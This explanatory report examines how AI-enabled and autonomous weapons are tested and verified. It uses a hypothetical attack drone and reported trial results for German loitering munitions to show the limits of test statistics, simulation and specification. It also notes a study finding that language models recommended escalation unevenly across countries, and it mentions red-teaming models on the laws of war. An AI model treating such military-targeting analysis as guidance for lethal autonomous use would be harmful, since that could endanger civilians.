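# Testing, evaluation, validation and verification of AI in weapon systems, and the two meanings of verification

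## The two meanings of verification and the weapons they apply to

The word "verification" has two established meanings for weapons. Engineers use it to mean checking whether a system meets its written specification. This is part of testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which an armed force uses to find out whether a weapon does what it should before the weapon enters service. People who negotiate and police arms treaties use the word to mean checking whether a state complies with an agreement that limits its weapons or their use. Both groups are now concerned with weapons that use artificial intelligence (AI), and they sometimes write about them in the same volume.

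A hypothetical drone, used as an example throughout this report, illustrates the difference. It carries a camera, an explosive charge and a computer running an image classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. An operator marks a search area on a map and launches the drone. The drone flies over the area and attacks when the classifier recognises an armoured vehicle, without further human action.

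Verifying a drone can mean checking that it meets its specification or that the state that owns it is complying with a treaty. A test engineer does the first, checking, for example, whether the drone recognises at least 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles in daylight from 500 metres. A foreign inspector does the second. Suppose the inspector's government and the drone's owner have signed a treaty that allows each side 500 such drones and forbids any that attack people. The inspector cannot establish compliance from the engineer's result, because the drone could meet its specification while its owner hides 200 more than the treaty allows. A state could also comply with the treaty even if its drones failed to recognise tanks.

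Like the drone, the treaty is hypothetical. In November 2026 a UN arms conference failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That same month, the International Committee of the Red Cross had called on governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control over the use of force.

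### What the drone has learned

A trained classifier recognises a tank from patterns it has extracted from examples, whereas older AI programs worked from fixed rules. Schörnig (2022) illustrates this with pet photographs in *AI for Arms Control*, a short paper for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt. A person labels the photographs as cats or dogs, and the software finds statistical similarities within each group and builds a model that can identify either animal in a new picture.

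In *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025) divide the training of a neural network, the usual kind of model today, into five steps. For the example drone, the steps would be roughly as follows. The developers collect many aerial photographs of armoured vehicles and of similar-looking things such as tractors and buses. They then balance the collection, because if most of the tanks appeared in snow, for instance, the model might learn to look for snow. A learning algorithm uses the photographs to adjust the network's many numerical settings until its answers mostly match the labels. Next, the developers test the model on some of the original photographs and correct its errors. Finally, people check its responses to particular inputs and tune it further. Some systems keep learning from feedback in the field, but most, including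 the example drone, do not.

The finished classifier gives each camera image a set of scores, such as 0.93 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.05 for "lorry". The designers choose the "armoured vehicle" score above which the drone attacks. Setting it higher makes the drone miss more tanks but hit fewer lorries.

Reinhold and colleagues describe such a model as a black box, because nobody can explain how it has stored what it learned. An engineer cannot look up its rule for tanks and compare it with the specification, and an inspector with a copy of the model file could not tell whether the drone would attack a person just by reading it. Good results in the fourth training step show only that the model can handle photographs like those in the original collection. In use, the drone may instead meet vehicles under camouflage nets, or a type of tank that came into service last year. Engineers use the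 term *distribution shift* for a difference between the data on which a system was trained or tested and the data it meets in use.

### AI-enabled weapons and autonomous weapons

An *AI-enabled weapon* is a weapon system in which software, usually trained on data, performs a function such as recognising or selecting targets. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The example drone is both, but many weapons are only one. If the drone outlined possible tanks on a screen and its operator decided whether to strike, it would be AI-enabled but not autonomous. The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships against incoming missiles, is autonomous, and it entered service around 1980, about three decades before the large neural networks that now classify images. According to a working paper on target selection (Sari, 2026), Phalanx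 searches, detects, assesses threats, tracks and fires with no operator input during the engagement.

A weapon's autonomy can also change from one use to the next. Many weapons have several modes with different levels of human oversight, as the arms control researcher Maaike Verbruggen points out in *Where to draw the line?* (2020), an article for the Dutch United Nations association. If the example drone had a "confirm before attack" setting, it would be an autonomous weapon whenever its crew switched that setting off.

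Militaries also use AI outside weapons. Reinhold and colleagues give the example of the Gospel, a program Israel has used to preselect targets in Gaza by analysing surveillance data. The Gospel is a *decision-support system*. It recommends targets, and people carry out the attack using other equipment. Lawyers disagree about whether the legal duties that apply to new weapons also apply to such systems.

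### The engineers' terms

A *specification* is the set of written requirements a system must meet. A weapon's *operating conditions* are the places, weather, targets, enemy actions and users for which an armed force has approved it.

*Testing* means running a system, or part of it, under chosen conditions and recording what it does. Flying the drone 200 times over a range dotted with tanks and buses is testing. *Evaluation* means judging from test results and other evidence how well the system performs, such as whether 190 correct recognitions in those 200 flights are good enough and whether the drone would do as well elsewhere. Many writers treat the two as the same, and *Testing*, an online guide to AI evaluation, lists "evaluation" as a synonym of its own title. The distinction is still useful, and the US Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) draws a similar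 one. It covers the planning and execution of tests separately from the data analysis that turns results into estimates of risk.

*Engineering verification* means establishing whether a system meets its written specification. Testing is one way to do this. *Test and Evaluation* (Scukanec, 2012), a conference talk by an engineer at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, quotes a US defence glossary that also lists analysis, examination and demonstration. An engineer might weigh the drone to check that it is within its mass limit, or calculate its range from its battery capacity, without flying it.

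*Validation* means establishing whether a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Pezzè and Young (2007), in *A Framework for Testing and Analysis*, a software engineering text, summarize it as the question "are we building the right software?" The drone's specification mentions only daylight. If the unit that receives the drone fights mostly at dusk and through smoke, the drone can pass engineering verification and fail validation, and the fault lies with whoever wrote the specification.

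Engineers distinguish verification from validation in different ways, and some glossaries define both as checks against stated requirements. Scukanec subtitled his talk "Are we confusing the issue?" In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, a chapter of a systems engineering handbook, Pullum holds that the general definitions stay the same when part of a system is AI, although the methods have to change.

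A *legal weapons review* is separate from these engineering tasks. It is a state's own assessment of whether it can lawfully use a new weapon, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct one. Some ethicists consider the engineering work a duty as well. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article in the just war tradition, argues that a state must carry out rigorous TEVV before it deploys an AI-enabled weapon.

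### The treaty makers' terms

*Arms control* is when states agree to limit their weapons or how they use them. *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) lists its main forms as limiting or reducing the numbers of weapons and forces, disarming to zero, and prohibiting particular weapons. The parties are often adversaries, and each would gain by arming in secret while the other kept its word. Schörnig explains that they therefore have to agree in advance on mechanisms that make cheating less likely.

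*Arms control verification* means establishing whether a state complies with an arms control agreement. In a companion chapter, Reinhold and Reuter (2024) describe it as a set of practical measures that treaty members use to observe, count or monitor particular activities and compare them with the agreed rules.

Verification is a politically important term in arms control. A 1985 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) opens with a US government agency's description of verification as "the critical element of arms control" and contrasts this with a Soviet statement that objected to "carrying it to absurd lengths". *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, still describes effective verification as essential to any nuclear agreement. Readers familiar with arms control will very likely think of inspectors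 when they see "verification of AI weapons".

### Verbruggen's chapter

Verbruggen's chapter "No, Not That Verification" covers the challenges of TEVV for AI in weapon systems. It was published in October 2022 in *Armament, Arms Control and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Thomas Reinhold and Niklas Schörnig. Her title is a warning to readers who take "verification" to mean checking compliance with a treaty. Most of the book's audience would have read it that way, because two other chapters use the word in that sense, one about the ban on chemical weapons and the other about nuclear verification.

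Verbruggen knew the audience well. According to her SIPRI staff profile, *Maaike Verbruggen*, she worked at the institute until 2017, mainly on autonomous weapons and drones. She then went to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel for a doctorate on what helps and hinders military innovation in AI. Her profile at CSDS, her research centre there, is also titled *Maaike Verbruggen* and lists internships in the arms control department of the Dutch foreign ministry and at the UN's disarmament office.

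In his own paper, Schörnig cites the chapter as forthcoming, with a working title that refers to "the problems with" TEVV. The published title uses "challenges" instead. Verbruggen had described some of the underlying problems in her 2020 article. She wrote that AI does not understand context or nuance and makes many mistakes, especially when the world does not look like its training data. Systems can also interact in unexpected ways, and because modern weapons are tightly connected, an accident could have serious consequences.

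Both points make testing harder. A test range contains only the situations that somebody thought to include. A team that tests the example drone in isolation will learn little about what happens when twenty of them share a search area, or when one receives an incorrect search area from another system.

The 2020 article also shows how easily the meaning of "verification" shifts. Discussing a possible ban on autonomous weapons, Verbruggen saw a risk of cheating because there was not yet a good solution for "the verification of software". She meant arms control verification, since a state could promise to keep a human in control and then load a program that operated without one. Two years later, she used the title of her chapter to tell readers to set that meaning aside.

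### How policy texts mix the two

A title that mentions verification may not show which meaning is intended. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers ways to check that states comply with arms control on AI. Pullum's handbook chapter uses "AI verification and validation" in the engineering sense. The panel in Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025) had "the verification challenge in AI" in its title and discussed benchmarks and testing. One of the speakers, Anja Kaspersen of the engineers' association IEEE, observed that technical and policy people often use the same terms with different meanings.

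Schörnig, who co-edited the volume containing Verbruggen's chapter, shifts between the two meanings within a single paper. He defines verification as a safeguard against cheating on treaties and keeps to that sense for several pages while explaining how AI could help inspectors translate documents or search satellite images. Near the end, he considers the danger that somebody might rig the inspectors' own algorithms for espionage or manipulation, and he adds, citing Verbruggen's chapter, that "verifying software code" is also an important issue. Here he seems to mean examining a program, which is much closer to the engineers' work, though the reason for it is distrust between states. In the next sentence he returns to "verification systems" in the treaty sense. Specialists will follow this, but a newcomer could easily conclude that inspectors already know how to check code.

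Sometimes both senses fit a single phrase. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, describes NATO's revised AI strategy as seeking "a verifiable framework of testing, evaluation, verification, and validation". Here "verification" has its engineering meaning. "Verifiable" seems to mean that somebody can check whether a member has followed the framework, but the phrase doesn't specify whether that would be the member's own ministry, an ally or an outsider. A policy brief on AI-enabled weapons in Africa by The Future Society proposes "regional verification capacity". Since the brief is about what governments buy and from whom, the phrase probably means shared facilities for checking purchases, but a diplomat could just as well read it as a call for a regional inspectorate.

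Loose usage of this kind may do harm even among engineers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the AI field has adopted the terms "verification" and "validation" from safety engineering but weakened the principles behind them. Under the original principles, the paper argues, many AI systems would count as unsafe for military use.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) mixes the two meanings of verification in a way that affects its argument. In a passage on nuclear verification, the paper describes how states check compliance with arms control treaties by satellite and electronic surveillance, and it stresses that these methods rest on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm. It then says that AI systems lack "analogous verification methods capable of detecting potential harmful outcomes before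 they ...". The methods are not analogous, because a satellite photograph of missile launchers shows how many a state has and is not meant to predict what a missile will do in flight. Predicting harmful behaviour is a task for TEVV, with missiles as much as with AI. In the drone example, an inspector who counts 700 drones where the treaty allows 500 has found a violation without knowing anything about the classifier. The treaty's other rule, against drones that attack people, is much harder to check because compliance depends on what the software does.

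## What testing and evaluation can show

The example drone made 190 correct recognitions in 200 test flights, which matches the 95 in 100 that its specification requires. However, a drone with a true recognition rate of only about 92% would still score 190 or better about one time in twenty, so the result does not prove that the drone meets the specification. An evaluator would also ask how many different vehicles were on the range, who launched the drone, whether the count includes drones that failed to take off, and whether anyone retrained the classifier during the tests.

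### Finding faults and predicting performance

Engineers do *developmental testing* while they are still building a weapon, to find faults. They choose the conditions most likely to cause trouble, so a crash can be a useful result. *Operational testing* comes later and is meant to show how well the weapon will perform for ordinary soldiers, who use it in realistic missions with the training and equipment they would have in service.

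What a failure means depends on the purpose of the test. Two Altius drones from the American company Anduril crashed in tests in November 2025, one after diving 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that such incidents were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and that failures are an intentional part of testing. That is a good answer if engineers were pushing the aircraft to their limits but a poor one if crews were flying ordinary missions, and the number of crashes alone doesn't show which was the case.

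In *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, Wood (2023) defends test failures more generally. He argues that if critics treat every fault as a reason to abandon a weapon, developers will hide faults instead of looking for them. He is probably right about this incentive, and it is also a reason to be wary of the success rates developers choose to publish.

The line between developmental and operational testing may soon blur. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, proposes to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Testers would pool data from a weapon's whole life and find faults early, when repairs are cheap. The pooled data would be harder to evaluate, though. If engineers were changing a drone every week, the data would come from flights of several different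 versions, often with experts at the controls.

### From stored photographs to the front line

The least expensive test uses *held-out data*, labelled photographs that the developers set aside before training. A computer can score the example drone's classifier on 10,000 of them in minutes. The score doesn't cover situations absent from the collection, and it can be too high if the developers took the training and test photographs on the same few flights, because the two sets will then look alike. Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, recommends a library of the most ambiguous cases, such as a convoy of pickup trucks of a type that both civilians and fighters drive.

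A classifier's score on photographs also doesn't measure how well the drone performs on missions. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a bus in one camera frame out of every 100, and the drone attacks on a single flag. If errors were independent from frame to frame, a bus that stayed in view for 100 frames would trigger an attack 63% of the time. Designers can require several flags in a row, but they can't tell from the photograph score whether that rule works. The think tank CNAS (2025) says more generally that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate with operational performance.

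*Simulation* tests whole missions. A program generates terrain, vehicles and weather, and the drone's software flies a simulated drone through them. Engineers can see whether the drone leaves its search area or attacks the same wreck twice, but they will miss problems caused by anything the programmers left out, such as dust on the lens or the way a real camera handles low sun.

In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, engineers connect the drone's actual computer, and sometimes its camera, to the simulator. This can reveal that the processor overheats or takes half a second too long to classify an image. It does not test the motors, battery, launcher or warhead, or anything the simulator leaves out.

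*Range trials* test the complete drone in flight. They catch mechanical and radio faults, but the flights are few and all take place in the landscape and weather of the range. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, show how this can mislead even careful developers with a hypothetical weapon whose training data cover many landscapes but whose field trials all take place in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing, because no trials take place there.

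*Monitoring in use* supplies results from real conditions, but only after the weapon enters service, and the results have gaps. A one-way drone destroys its own camera, so the unit needs another aircraft to see what it hit. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a strike that a reconnaissance drone filmed. Even when another aircraft films the attack, nobody records the tanks that the attacking drone flew past without recognising.

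### How much a run of successes proves

Short of a mathematical proof, which engineers can supply only for limited properties of a network, confidence in a drone rests on counting. Let *p* be its true failure rate. The chance that it succeeds in *n* independent trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect run leaves plausible, testers set this chance equal to 5% and solve for *p*:

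*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a drone completes 20 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 13.9%, because a drone that failed 13.9% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 20. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1.0%. Showing a failure rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, or about 4,740 trials if one fails. When no trial fails, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

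Few armies can afford thousands of test flights that each destroy the weapon. In early 2026, Germany was preparing to buy 4,350 HX-2 attack drones, with simulators and training equipment, for €267.7 million, according to ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), which reproduces a POLITICO report. Making 2,995 one-way test flights would use up more than two-thirds of those drones.

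The formula also rests on two assumptions. One is that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect or predict the outcome of another. Suppose the example drone makes 300 successful flights, but over only 20 combinations of vehicle, background and light, and always gets the same result within each combination. The testers then have only 20 independent trials, and the bound goes back up from 1.0% to 13.9%. Shared software has a similar effect. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* relays a report that more than a dozen drone boats running Anduril's software automatically went idle in one incident in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions. It would be wrong to count that as a dozen separate failures, or to count a dozen boats sailing home together as a dozen separate successes.

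The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample from the conditions of use. Wood gives the example of six American F-22 fighters that flew across the Pacific in 2007. Their computers crashed at the international date line, disabling navigation, fuel systems and some communications. Thousands of flights over the continental United States would not have revealed the fault.

Neither assumption holds in war, because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose a pattern of netting hides a tank from the classifier, and only one tank in 1,000 carries it during the trials. The failure rate from this cause is 0.1%. Once the enemy discovers the weakness, it will put the netting on every tank, and the same drone with the same software will fail nearly every time.

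### The trial records of two German drones

Germany's new attack drones have an unusually public record of tests. Helsing's HX-2 uses its camera and software to identify a target, and once a pilot confirms the choice, it flies the rest of the attack by itself. That makes it AI-enabled but, in this mode, not autonomous. Its competitor is Virtus, from the start-up Stark.

In October 2025 the HX-2 and Virtus took part in a secret comparison at the Munster training area. According to UNITED24 Media, the HX-2 hit its target in all 17 launches and Virtus missed twice. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that Virtus also missed both its targets at a British Army exercise in Kenya, where one of the drones caught fire on impact. The British Army used the HX-2 there 15 times. Molinelli (2025), in *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya*, notes that company staff handled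 only the first launch and soldiers of a Scottish battalion did the rest, which brings the trial closer to operational testing.

Reported results from Ukraine were much worse. In German defence ministry data seen by POLITICO, five of 14 HX-2 deployments reached their target. The US Army later tried the drone in Lithuania, and Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing's HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports 15 hits and two near misses in 17 flights with electronic jamming.

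| Trial | Drone | Hits | True hit rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munster, October 2025 | HX-2 | 17 of 17 | 80–100% |
| Munster and Kenya, 2025 | Virtus | 0 of 4 | 0–60% |
| Ukraine, front line | HX-2 | 5 of 14 | 13–65% |
| Lithuania, 2026 | HX-2 | 15 of 17 | 64–99% |

The last column contains 95% ranges, based on the same two assumptions. These ranges allow for error in both directions, so they are slightly wider than the one-sided bound.

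Helsing objected that the Ukrainian sample was too small for reliable conclusions. The sample does give a poor estimate of the hit rate, since it is consistent with anything from 13% to 65%, but it is large enough to compare with Munster. Across both sets there were 31 flights and nine failures, all in Ukraine. If the drone had been equally reliable in both places, the chance of all nine failures happening in Ukraine would be about 1 in 10,000. Something was different, whether it was the conditions, the version of the drone or the definition of success.

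The published accounts do not settle why the drones failed. According to the ministry's data, most failures came from technical problems, such as unstable video and limits in acquiring targets. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026), following Bloomberg, reports that jamming cut the link to operators. RBC-Ukraine adds that, according to a classified presentation, only 25% of the drones managed to launch in front-line tests. Helsing disputes that they often fail at take-off. If the figure is right, the hit rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated per launch or per attempted launch. "17 hits in 17 launches" leaves out any drone that failed to launch. If a quarter of the drones launched and all of those hit their targets, the hit rate would be 100% per launch but 25% per attempt.

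Virtus's reported results, by contrast, improved. DroneXL (2026) reports that by December 2025 Germany's most senior soldier was citing hit probabilities above 90% for both drones. A drone with a true hit rate of 90% would miss four times in a row only once in 10,000 such series, so either Stark had improved Virtus or the later trials were easier. An improvement would be the intended result of developmental testing. The targets in December were the size of a truck, and without the number of launches an outsider cannot calculate a confidence interval for the "above 90%" figure.

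The HX-2 drone completed trials with live warheads against hard targets at the Meppen test centre in November 2026, and the Virtus drone had done so in August, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Such trials show whether the warhead works, not whether the software finds the right vehicle. German troops then flew both drones with inert warheads against tank targets in Lithuania, as InternetUA's *Зі штучним інтелектом. Німецька армія випробовувала у Литві два нові види безпілотників-камікадзе* (2026) reports. Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, expected soldiers to receive the first drones before the end of the year.

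The Pentagon has been running a much larger contest, for which 49 companies took 79 types of attack drone to Camp Grayling in Michigan in June 2026. Each company brought 20 drones for missions that included long-range strikes and close-quarters assaults (Alaska Native News, *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*, 2026). Nineteen companies went on to a further round (sUAS News, *Ukrainian company General Cherry advances to the second stage*, 2026). By September the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the top performers (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026).

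Luck helps decide who wins a contest with many entrants. Suppose all 49 companies had drones with the same true hit rate of 80%, and each company fired its 20 drones once. The chance that at least one company hit 20 out of 20 would be 43%. Buyers should therefore expect the winners to do somewhat worse in service than on the range. Another round of flights helps, because a company that was only lucky in June will probably not be lucky again.

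### When most vehicles are not targets

The failures discussed so far have all been missed targets. The example drone can also attack something that is not a target, and a good test score can be badly misleading about this kind of failure.

Suppose the drone searches an area where 1 vehicle in 200 is a lawful target. The classifier detects 99% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles. Among 20,000 vehicles, it would flag 99 of the 100 targets and 199 of the 19,900 others. If the drone attacked all 298 flagged vehicles, only about a third of them would be lawful targets.

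The same classifier would look excellent on a test range. If the testers set out 100 tanks and 100 buses, it would flag 99 tanks and one bus, so 99% of the flagged vehicles would be targets. The only difference between the two cases is the *base rate*, the share of targets among all the vehicles the drone sees. On a range, the testers choose that share.

For 95% of flagged vehicles in the search area to be targets, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 3,800 non-target vehicles. By the formula for perfect runs, demonstrating that rate would require testing about 11,400 different non-target vehicles without a false alarm. The drone's specification sets a figure for recognising armoured vehicles but none for avoiding false alarms on buses, so the drone could pass its tests without anyone measuring its false alarm rate.

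### Simulation and physical trials

Numbers like these are the best argument for simulation. A simulator can run thousands of missions without using up a drone, and it can put a drone over a crowded street without endangering anyone. DOT&E considers live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible". In an earlier report, DOT&E said the Joint Simulation Environment made it possible to test the F-35 fighter adequately, because pilots could face dense threats in the simulator.

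As a condition, the office requires testers to keep comparing the simulator's predictions with the results of physical tests. Extra simulated missions reduce only the error from having a small sample. If the simulator's smoke leaves the outline of a tank too crisp, all 2,995 missions share that mistake, and the 0.1% bound applies only to the simulation.

Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that this kind of gap is both large and hard to foresee. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, uses crashes that self-driving car companies must report to the American road safety regulator. She sorts the Californian crashes of 2023 into four kinds:

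- In 50%, the car had possibly detected an obstacle that did not exist. It braked hard, and the driver behind ran into it.
- In 33%, another road user did something that the software had not predicted.
- In 10%, the car failed to detect a real obstacle.
- In 7%, it detected everything correctly but planned a bad manoeuvre.

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the missed obstacles and the bad plans, which make up 17% of the crashes. The rest emerged once the cars were on public roads. Her main example is a 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then failed to detect her underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. Cummings concludes that developers cannot bring any data-driven AI system to maturity through simulation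 alone. She therefore argues that governments should build physical test ranges for military AI and agree on shared test protocols, especially since the United States has cut its testing staff.

Her figure of 50% counts cars that other drivers struck from behind. About 30% of crashes between human drivers are also rear-end collisions, so some of the crashes she counts would have happened without any phantom obstacle. Her argument still holds, because unexpected actions by others account for nearly twice as many crashes as the two anticipated kinds together.

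A bigger difficulty is that the faults appeared in daily traffic, among people who were not part of a test. A physical range is far more controlled, so her evidence supports monitoring in use at least as strongly as it supports the ranges she recommends. Weapon developers have no peacetime equivalent of years of driving in San Francisco traffic.

Cummings objects to relying only on simulation, which DOT&E does not propose, so they disagree less than it first appears. The sensible approach is probably to use physical trials to find situations missing from the simulator, then have programmers add them and run thousands of variations. For example, a pedestrian under the car is easy to simulate now, but few people would have thought of it before October 2023.

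### Updates and retraining

Every figure so far applies to only one version of a drone. Retraining changes many of a network's numerical settings together, so a classifier retrained to recognise a new tank may start to misclassify a bus that it used to get right. Nobody can tell whether this has happened by reading the new settings. The 300 successful flights tested the old version, so they don't show how reliable the retrained one is.

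How much testing has to be repeated depends on the change. A new colour scheme on the operator's map does not affect the classifier's test results, provided that the map and the classifier are separate programs. If the designers only change the score above which the drone attacks, they can apply the new threshold to recorded images without flying again. If they retrain the network, they have to repeat the whole series of tests, starting with held-out data. Computers can repeat the early stages overnight, but the flights cost as much as they did the first time.

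Updates are also becoming more frequent. Army Recognition describes the ability to update autonomy and jamming protection quickly as central to what Helsing and Stark offer Germany. If the German army retrained the HX-2's software every month and required 300 flights each time, it would use 3,600 drones a year, more than four-fifths of the 4,350 in the planned order. In practice an army will fly far fewer and rely on stored images and simulation. These also become less reliable with reuse, because developers who check each new version against the same images will gradually tune the classifier to them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that much the same will happen with test ranges.

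Test results can become outdated even if the software stays the same, because the enemy's vehicles and tactics change. Callahan calls a single round of testing before deployment "dangerously insufficient" and wants armed forces to retest continuously with data from operations and exercises.

### When the component is a large language model

Militaries are also interested in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, mainly for planning. In the drone example, a language model could use the commander's written order to mark the search area on the map, instead of the operator.

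This component is harder to test, partly because there is no fixed list of categories. A person can check whether the classifier has correctly labelled an object "armoured vehicle" or "lorry". The order, however, could take thousands of forms, with abbreviations, spelling mistakes and references to earlier messages, and several search areas might be acceptable. Callahan similarly argues that no simple accuracy score can capture proportionality, the legal rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. He proposes *benchmarks*, sets of scenarios written for a particular military task, in which evaluators would check, for instance, whether a model suggests a smaller munition when a school stands near the target. The score would then depend on the judgement of whoever decides which answers are good.

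Scenarios about one subject can expose a bias that general tests would miss. Callahan's employer Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave several language models national security scenarios written by experts. The models recommended escalation more readily for the United States and the United Kingdom than for China, Russia or India. Scale AI has an interest in the matter because it builds such evaluations, but the finding is a useful warning against buying a general-purpose model based on its general scores. Callahan also wants *red teams*, groups that try to trick a model into breaking the laws of war.

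Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Suppose a model responds to a particular order by drawing a search area, and 1 time in 20 that area includes a hospital. A tester who tries the order once has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The tester would need 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and those tries would cover only one wording of one order.

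Cummings considers generative AI, the family that includes language models, highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because of this variability. She also cites poor results in mathematics and spatial reasoning, including a figure of 53% from a 2023 paper, but these results come from models that developers have long since replaced. The variability is a sounder objection, although engineers can reduce it by making the model always output its most probable next word. The same order will then nearly always produce the same search area, but changing one word of the order may still produce a different area.

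## Engineering verification and the difficulty of specifying a learned system

Test results become evidence for engineering verification only when somebody compares them with a written requirement. Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Verification and Validation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) give the usual civilian definition of verification: "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, the international standard for systems engineering, uses the same wording. NASA, the American space agency, defines it more concretely as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements.

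The US military's definition is slightly broader. The *Systems Engineering Guidebook* (2022), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, says verification provides evidence that a system "performs its intended functions" and meets the performance requirements in its specification. The reference to intended functions could matter for the example drone, whose specification sets no limit on false alarms. In practice, engineers work through a list of requirements, so the broader definition helps only if that list includes a requirement about buses.

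### Four methods and a table of evidence

Engineers usually use four methods of verification. *Inspection*, which the Pentagon calls examination, means looking at the product or its drawings. NASA's example is a requirement that a safety arming pin carry a red flag with the words "Remove Before Flight". *Analysis* means calculating or modelling how the product will behave, often before anyone has built it. NASA also counts similarity to an older product that has already passed as a form of analysis, though this works better for a bracket than for a retrained classifier. *Demonstration* means showing that the product can do something, without detailed measurements. A pilot might sit in a mock-up cockpit and reach for every control. *Test* is the subject of the previous section, and NASA considers it the most resource-intensive of the four.

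A *verification matrix* is a table that links every requirement to a method and a piece of evidence. The Pentagon guidebook has engineers start it while they are still analysing the requirements, which brings to light early any requirement that nobody knows how to check. Part of the example drone's matrix might look like this:

| Requirement | Method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The arming pin shall carry a red warning flag | Inspection | Signed record and photograph |
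| The wings shall withstand the force of launch | Analysis | Stress calculation |
| An operator wearing gloves shall be able to mark a search area | Demonstration | Record of an operator doing so |
| The drone shall recognise at least 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles in daylight from 500 metres | Test | Results of test flights |

When a result differs from a requirement, NASA tells engineers to stop and find out whether the product or the procedure was at fault. The project can then fix the product and repeat the check, or it can ask for a waiver that relaxes the requirement. A completed verification matrix may therefore include failures accepted under a waiver.

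NASA also separates design verification, which engineers do once, from acceptance checks, which they repeat on every unit built. For the drone's classifier, an acceptance check could be as simple as confirming that each drone carries an exact copy of the verified file.

### Why "recognise an armoured vehicle" is an incomplete requirement

The last row of the table looks much like the others, but it depends on a term, "armoured vehicle", that the specification can't fully define. The difficulty comes from the following argument:

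1. Engineering verification compares a system with its specification.
2. Nobody can write "recognise an armoured vehicle" as a complete rule.
3. Developers therefore train the classifier on examples, and its behaviour on other images depends on whatever patterns it extracted from them.
4. So the drone can meet every written requirement and still behave in ways its users do not want.

The second premise is easy to test by trying to write the rule. Suppose an engineer writes that an armoured vehicle has tracks and a turret. This leaves out wheeled troop carriers and arguably includes a tracked excavator, whose cab also turns. Adding "armour" doesn't help, because a camera image doesn't show how thick a steel panel is. The engineer would also have to decide whether to count burnt-out tanks, inflatable decoys and a tank with only its gun showing from behind a barn. Even a perfect rule about tracks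 and turrets would not be enough, because the classifier receives pixel values, so somebody would also have to write a rule for recognising a track from those values. *Toward a Methodology for the Verification and Validation of AI-Based Systems*, a paper from the car industry, describes this as a "semantic gap" between the symbols people use to write requirements and the statistics learned components use.

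SEBoK's *System Verification*, an article in an online systems engineering reference, describes the purpose of verification as finding faults introduced when engineers transform one thing into another. When a programmer turns a requirement into code, a reviewer can compare the two, but a reviewer can't compare a requirement with a trained network's numerical settings in this way. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) points out that checking the training program doesn't solve this problem, because a correct program can still produce a model that has learned the wrong thing.

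The conclusion holds for ordinary software too, since every specification leaves something out and plenty of conventional programs have met their requirements and disappointed their users. But a programmer who reaches a gap in the requirements has to write code to fill it, and a reviewer can later question that code. Training fills the gaps without producing a line of code that a reviewer could question. Jöckel and colleagues add that a trained model has no equivalent of an individual fault that engineers can locate and repair. If the drone's classifier performs too poorly, the developers have to build a new model and collect new test images for it.

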